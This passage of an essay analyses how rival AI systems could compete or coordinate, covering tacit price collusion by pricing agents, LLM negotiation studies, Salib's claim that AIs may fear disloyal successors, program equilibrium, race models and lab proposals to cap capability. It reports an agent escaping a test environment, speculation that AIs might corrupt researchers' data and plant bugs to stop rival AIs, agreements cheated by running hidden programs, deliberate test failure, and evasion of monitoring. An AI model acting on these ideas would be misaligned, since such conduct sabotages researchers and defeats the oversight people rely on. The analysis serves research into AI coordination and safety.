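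Sellers can also stop competing without negotiating at all. Suppose two pricing agents sell the same product and earn 50 each per period at a high price. If one undercuts the other, it earns 100 once, after which the other cuts its price as well and neither earns anything. With δ as the value of next period's earnings relative to this period's, keeping the price high is better when:

50 / (1 − δ) > 100

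This holds whenever δ is above 0.5. Agents that can change prices many times a day lose almost nothing by waiting one period, so δ is close to 1 and undercutting rarely pays. In 2020, Emilio Calvano and colleagues reported that simple learning programs in a simulated market settled on prices above the competitive level without communicating. The programs responded to a price cut with a price war, then went back to high prices.

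While such an arrangement lasts, getting slightly better at undercutting the rival earns nothing. The stronger agent may still earn more, because lower costs would give it a larger profit on each sale. It may also have a better disagreement point, meaning that it would earn more than its rival if bargaining failed. Suppose a price war would leave it with 20 per period and its rival with nothing. If they negotiated an equal split of the 80 saved by avoiding the war, it would get 60 in total and its rival 40. But agents that can't communicate may have no way to arrange an unequal division of profits, and may stay at the price they have both learned.

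The arrangement works partly because a price cut doesn't get rid of the other seller. But Garfinkel and Skaperdas point to models in which winning removes the rival for good. In those models, caring more about the future makes the sides arm more heavily or prefer war to settlement, because the winner no longer has to share or arm.

### When a better rival helps both sides

Negotiators can also increase the total they divide, for instance by finding an order size that suits both. A rival's improvement then helps an agent if the total grows by a larger factor than the agent's share shrinks. In Liang and Xu's experiment, pairs of the weakest models captured 91.0% of the possible gains and pairs of flagship models captured 98.9%, so the flagship pairs had almost 9% more to divide. A side that started with half would gain as long as its share stayed above 46%.

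Much of the improvement came from avoiding mistakes. In 19.2% of negotiations between the weakest models, one side accepted a contract that would lose it money. Flagship models never did this when matched against themselves. Once models could avoid such errors, a better rival brought little benefit. Replacing one GPT-5-mini with GPT-5.2 barely changed the two sides' total, and the weaker side lost part of its share.

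Longer negotiations also used up some of the gains. Flagships took 3.25 rounds on average and the weakest models 2.75. After losses from delay, both kept about 65% of the possible gains. A smarter pair of negotiators was therefore better for both sides only if delay did little to reduce the gains.

Project Deal is similarly ambiguous. People represented by Opus completed about two more deals each than people represented by Haiku, which might mean that Opus found trades Haiku would have missed. But the all-Opus run that determined the real exchanges produced 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three runs. Some of Opus's extra deals in the mixed markets may have come at the expense of people with weaker agents.

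Trade can matter more when rivals have different things to offer and would lose access to them by fighting. *Rules for Dividing a Disputed Resource* finds that if the gains from trade are large enough, some ways of dividing a disputed resource allow peace without arming. But under Nash bargaining, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains over what each would get without a deal, both sides always arm to some extent. Large gains from trade therefore end the rivalry only if the rule for sharing them gives little enough weight to what each side could take by force.

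## Could rival AI systems agree to stop improving?

Rival AI systems might agree to stop improving if improvement endangered both the system that improved and its rivals, and if each could quickly detect when another broke the agreement. Rivals that settle one dispute can keep building capability for the next, and an agreement to stop improving would save them that effort. But a freeze between equally capable systems also keeps them equal, which is when a small secret gain most changes a system's chance of winning a dispute.

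### Why an AI might fear its successor

Salib, a law professor, argues that most AI systems able to improve themselves would have good reason not to, because an AI that built a stronger AI would face the same danger that humans face from advanced AI. The standard argument for that danger is that a highly capable machine can have any goal, and almost any goal gives it a reason to gather resources and protect itself. The argument adds that nobody yet knows how to align such a machine, meaning to make sure that its goals match its maker's.

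His example is an AI that learned its goals from rewards for making paperclips. Suppose it trains a stronger AI with the same rewards. If each machine is rewarded only for the clips it makes itself, the new machine will compete with the original for steel, and will be better at it. Sharing a single reward between them doesn't solve the problem, because AI systems often learn goals that were only correlated with the reward during training. The original may have come to value bending metal into clips, while its successor discovers casting and comes to value that. The original then gets less of what it values, even though more paperclips are made. The same thing could happen if the AI retrained itself instead of building a separate machine.

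In an experiment that Salib cites, an AI learned to open chests in a game where keys were scarce. When researchers gave it twice as many keys as chests, it still collected every key before opening the last chest.

An AI will hold back for this reason only if it recognises the danger before it learns to align a successor. Salib expects AI systems to learn to recognise the danger first, then to improve AI, and then to align it, because he thinks each is harder than the last. Most people can follow the argument for AI risk, few can advance the state of the art, and nobody has solved alignment. When he wrote the paper in 2024, GPT-4 could explain the danger but wasn't very good at AI research. He therefore predicts that progress will level off around human ability, at least if AI systems have a say in it, though they would have no reason to wait once they solved alignment.

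The argument is weakest for improvements that leave an AI's goals alone. An AI that gets more computing power can run the same network faster, which also increases its cognition. Salib accepts that this carries less risk, though he thinks a very large increase in speed might change an AI's priorities. He also expects humans to notice an AI building a chip factory, but renting computers would be less conspicuous. Extra computation during play can make up for less training, as with the Hex programs, so rivals that all refused to retrain could still compete hard.

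### Prisoner's dilemma or stag hunt?

Even if every AI would rather not improve, fear that the others will could force them all to. In the earlier contest, two equal rivals compete for a prize of 100, and each one's chance of winning is its share of the total spending. Here, each can either hold, by spending 1, or race, by spending 25. The third column of the table gives the expected profits when improvement is safe. The last column adds Salib's danger, with a one-in-three chance that a racing agent's successor keeps any prize it wins for itself.

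| This agent | Its rival | Profit if improvement is safe | Profit if successors may be disloyal |
|---|---|---|---|
| holds | holds | 49 | 49 |
| races | holds | 71 | 39 |
| races | races | 25 | 8 |
| holds | races | 3 | 3 |

If improvement is safe, the choice between racing to improve and holding still is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each AI does better by racing whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both held. If successors would be disloyal, the choice becomes a stag hunt, in which each AI does best to hold if its rival holds and to race if its rival races. The name comes from a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together but can each catch a hare alone, so each should hunt the stag only if the other does.

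Salib suggests in a note that AI development may be a stag hunt, which he thinks is somewhat easier to resolve than a prisoner's dilemma. In this example the difference is large. In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent does better by racing even if its rival is certain to hold, so no amount of trust is enough. In the stag hunt, an agent should hold if it thinks its rival is more than 36% likely to hold. The game is a stag hunt when the risk of a disloyal successor is between about 23% and 44%. Below that range it is a prisoner's dilemma, and above it an agent should hold even if its rival races.

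Salib also expects coordination to be easier if few AI systems can improve themselves. Several dozen human laboratories can make breakthroughs in AI, but the first self-improving AI would be alone, and only a few others might follow soon after. If each party to a deal independently had a 95% chance of keeping it, a deal among three would hold 86% of the time, and a deal among forty only 13% of the time. But the number of self-improving AIs would not stay small if humans kept building them. Salib speculates that the AIs might prevent this by corrupting researchers' data and adding bugs to their code.

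### How dangerous racing has to be

Roussel and colleagues find similar thresholds in their model of two states, which is an analogy for rival AI systems. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its superintelligence, and both states then suffer the catastrophe. Let a safe victory be worth 1, let the loser of a safe race get nothing, and let luck be at the lower of the two levels that the paper considers. The paper's formulas then give these results for equal states:

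- If a catastrophe would cost less than about 1.6 times the value of victory, both race.
- If it would cost between 1.6 and 8.9 times that value, each pauses if it expects the other to pause.
- If it would cost more, each pauses whatever the other does.

Doubling the amount of luck lowers the two thresholds to about 0.8 and 2.2, because a head start then raises the chance of winning by less. A smaller difference between winning and losing has a similar effect. If the loser kept 30% of the value of victory, the lower threshold would fall from 1.6 to 0.8.

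A gap between the states makes a joint pause harder. A state that leads by half a unit of capability will pause however mild a catastrophe would be, because it expects to win anyway. But the laggard will join it only if a catastrophe would be more than 4.1 times as bad as victory would be good. Racing raises the laggard's chance of winning from 0.7% to 2.9%. That gain is small, but so is the danger, because the laggard seldom wins and therefore seldom causes a catastrophe. Relative to the danger it creates, the laggard gains about twice as much from racing as an equal would. So a catastrophe need not be as bad for equal states to pause together as for unequal ones, even though Roussel and colleagues find that states at parity are the most likely to be drawn into a mutual race.

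Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that a worse catastrophe does not deter a race once it has begun. His model assumes that the rival will go on accelerating. A player that waits therefore faces the same catastrophe as one that races, so the harm from catastrophe cancels out of the decision, which then depends only on the fear of coming second.

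The disagreement is about whether a player's own restraint makes it safer. In Roussel's model it does if the other state also pauses, whereas in Tan's the other side is already going ahead. As remedies, Tan proposes making whoever deploys an unsafe system privately liable for it and sharing the prize. The danger Salib describes would work partly like private liability, because a disloyal successor harms its maker even if it harms nobody else.

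### Programs that read each other

Salib suggests that AI systems could escape the arms race by showing each other their code. The idea comes from work on program equilibrium, which the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. In his setting, each player submits a program that reads the other player's program and then acts. A pair of programs is in equilibrium if neither player could gain by submitting a different one.

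Suppose both rivals in the table's prisoner's dilemma submit this program:

*If the other program is identical to this one, hold. Otherwise, race.*

Each program reads the other, finds that they match, and holds, so each side earns 49. If one player submits any other program, its rival spends 25, and the player can earn at most 25. Neither player has a reason to switch, even though they meet only once and have no reason to trust each other, because cheating is punished in the same move.

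Such programs are fragile, because two that differ by one comma would race. In 2014, Mihály Bárász and colleagues described more tolerant programs, which cooperate when they can prove that their opponent will cooperate with them. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed another, which usually simulates its opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. With a small probability it cooperates without running the simulation, which keeps two such programs from simulating each other forever.

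All of these schemes assume that each player runs the program it shows. Tennenholtz's players hand their programs to a computer that runs exactly what it receives. Rival AI systems have no such computer, so a system could show a peaceful program and run another, or let a second copy keep improving on machines its rival doesn't know about. Some chips can sign a fingerprint of the software they have loaded, but the signature provides no evidence about what other machines are running.

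Neural networks are also much harder to read than short programs. A network's behaviour depends on billions of numbers, with no readable line such as "hold if the rival holds". Salib acknowledges in a note that the other AI would have to be able to understand the relevant code, and that this may be a hard problem. He understates the difficulty for his own argument, because he expects AI systems to fear improvement on the grounds that they can't read a successor's goals well enough to align it. If they learned to read networks well enough to trust a rival, they might also learn to check a successor, and would then have less reason to stop improving. Both parts of his argument can be right only if an AI can understand an equal but not something smarter than itself.

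Two AIs that are copies of each other can avoid having to interpret each other's weights, because they can check that the weights match without understanding them. Salib suggests that an AI could partly infer a rival's plans if the rival were an exact copy. But copies with different memories or instructions may act differently, and a goal such as "maximise the metal that I bend" sets each copy against the others. One of Payne's simulated crises, between two copies of Claude, escalated to nuclear use.

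Simulating an AI doesn't require understanding it either, but the AI would have to hand over its whole network. Its rival could then copy any improvements or search the network for flaws. The network might also behave differently if it detected the simulation.

### How soon anyone would notice

Inspectors would have to keep checking that the systems had not improved, because even a perfect reading of a system shows only its current state. If the systems were equally capable, inspectors would also have to notice small changes. In Hex, a player that secretly used 20% more training computation than an otherwise equal opponent would win about 56% of games, however much computation both sides had agreed to allow. If the prize were worth 100, this would raise the player's expected winnings from 50 to nearly 56.

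Delay is as much of a problem as imprecision. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies developing AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. Whenever the more advanced company's AI is ahead of safety research, a disaster may permanently end both companies' profits. Each company can race at full speed or pace itself by improving its AI only as fast as safety research advances. The companies are an analogy for AI systems, but the reasoning applies to any rivals that can't see each other's latest work.

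If the risk of disaster is low, the companies can't sustain pacing. At intermediate risk, both racing and pacing are stable, as in a stag hunt. At high risk, pacing is stable but having every company race is not, because a leader would rather slow down for a while than stay exposed to the risk. Faster safety research and more patient companies make pacing easier to sustain.

Fudenberg and Koh then suppose that each company's progress stays hidden for a fixed time, until it deploys the new model. A company that breaks the agreement can race unseen during that time. When its rival finds out and starts racing too, the company that broke the agreement keeps its lead.

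To see how much the lag matters, suppose that racing raises a company's own profit by 20% a year and lowers its rival's by 10%. Suppose also that safety advances half as fast as a racing company, that the companies discount future profits at 30% a year, and that the risk is constant whenever AI is ahead of safety. These rates are only illustrative. Fudenberg and Koh's formula gives the longest lag at which neither company gains by cheating:

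| Yearly risk of disaster while AI is ahead of safety | Longest lag at which pacing is stable |
|---|---|
| below 5% | none |
| 6% | about 11 months |
| 7% | 2 years |
| 8% | 3.5 years |
| 9% | 6 years |
| 10% or more | any |

A company that cheats also risks the disaster, so the agreement can survive a longer lag when racing is more dangerous. When the risk is moderate, the companies can gain by committing to reveal their progress before deployment. Fudenberg and Koh give the example of outside evaluators who work inside a company and track its unreleased models.

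The size of a cheat's lead depends on how fast it improves as well as how long it goes unnoticed. An AI that improved ten times as fast as these companies could build the same lead in a tenth of the time, so its rivals would need to check on it far more often.

### Language models in a development race

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had language models play a simple race between AI companies. In each round, both players choose between safe development, which moves them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moves them one and a half steps and pays more immediately. The race ends at a random time after at least five rounds, and whoever is ahead wins a prize of 100. The winner may then lose everything, with a probability proportional to the share of rounds in which it chose unsafe development. For a winner that was unsafe in every round, this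 probability is 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

The models differed widely in how often they chose unsafe development. Over the first five rounds, GPT-5-nano chose it 17% of the time, Claude Sonnet 5 22% and Claude Opus 5 33%, while three Gemini models chose it between 73% and 83% of the time. Human players in an earlier experiment averaged 56%. Equally capable systems might therefore not be equally willing to hold back, and a cautious model could face one that usually races.

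An agreement backed by the threat of renewed racing also works only if the agents respond to what their rivals do. For humans and Claude Sonnet 5, the opponent's previous move was the best predictor of their next choice. For GPT-5-nano, the best predictor was the gap between the players, and for two of the Gemini models it was the stated level of risk. GPT-5.4-nano's choices had no strong predictor.

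In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 20% of the time when it was leading or tied for the lead and 33% of the time when it was last. This fits the finding that laggards are more tempted to race, but a prompt describing the company's executive as fond of risk was enough to reverse the pattern. With that prompt, GPT-5-nano made unsafe choices 63% of the time when it was leading or tied and 50% of the time when it was last.

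It isn't clear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested this thoroughly only for a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17%. The stronger models may have done better. All the models were making choices for imaginary companies, so the results don't show whether an AI would fear its own successor.

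### The laboratories' proposals

AI companies began discussing a limit of their own in late 2026. This is again an analogy, because companies rather than AI systems would make the agreement. But AI systems would have the same difficulty deciding what to measure.

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they would loosen the limits as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and would require developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. They want shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind. OpenAI says that it hurt its competitive position in September by pausing the training of its most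 capable models after an AI agent escaped from a test environment. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check it or what would happen to a company that broke it.

Its suggested measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 10 is, on average, as uncertain about the next piece of text as if it were choosing among ten equally likely options, so a lower score is better. Developers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called loss. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had published the company's own scores a week earlier. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, quotes him as saying that publishing them gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position, but that the need for shared safety measures mattered more. Publishing such scores early shortens the lag that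 makes cheating attractive.

Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures, but saw three drawbacks in using loss as a limit. One is that loss is measured after pretraining, when a model has learned to predict text, and so leaves out reinforcement learning, which later teaches it to solve problems and write code. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the reply, OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's overall measure of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

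Kaplan's second objection is that the measure is easy to game. A company could change its training so that the loss looked worse while the model was just as capable, at almost no cost. Developers have a reason to make their models look better than they are on most tests, but under a limit they would have a reason to make them look worse, which is usually easier. AI systems that had agreed to stop improving could do the same by deliberately failing each other's tests.

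Third, he objects that limiting pretraining would push companies towards reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to produce AI that departs from human intentions. He suggests also tracking capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. These measures would cover more of what matters, but a model that can evade monitoring might also be able to hide its results on the other tests.

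Equal rivals under a partial limit have good reason to move their effort to whatever it doesn't cover, because that effort can still improve their odds of winning. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates how much progress a limit on perplexity would still allow. Among reasoning models that anyone can download, capability at a fixed perplexity has risen 52% as fast as the capability of the best such models (margin of error 35% to 75%). If the same is true of the leading companies' private models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It would slow progress less if companies shifted what they saved on pretraining to reinforcement learning.
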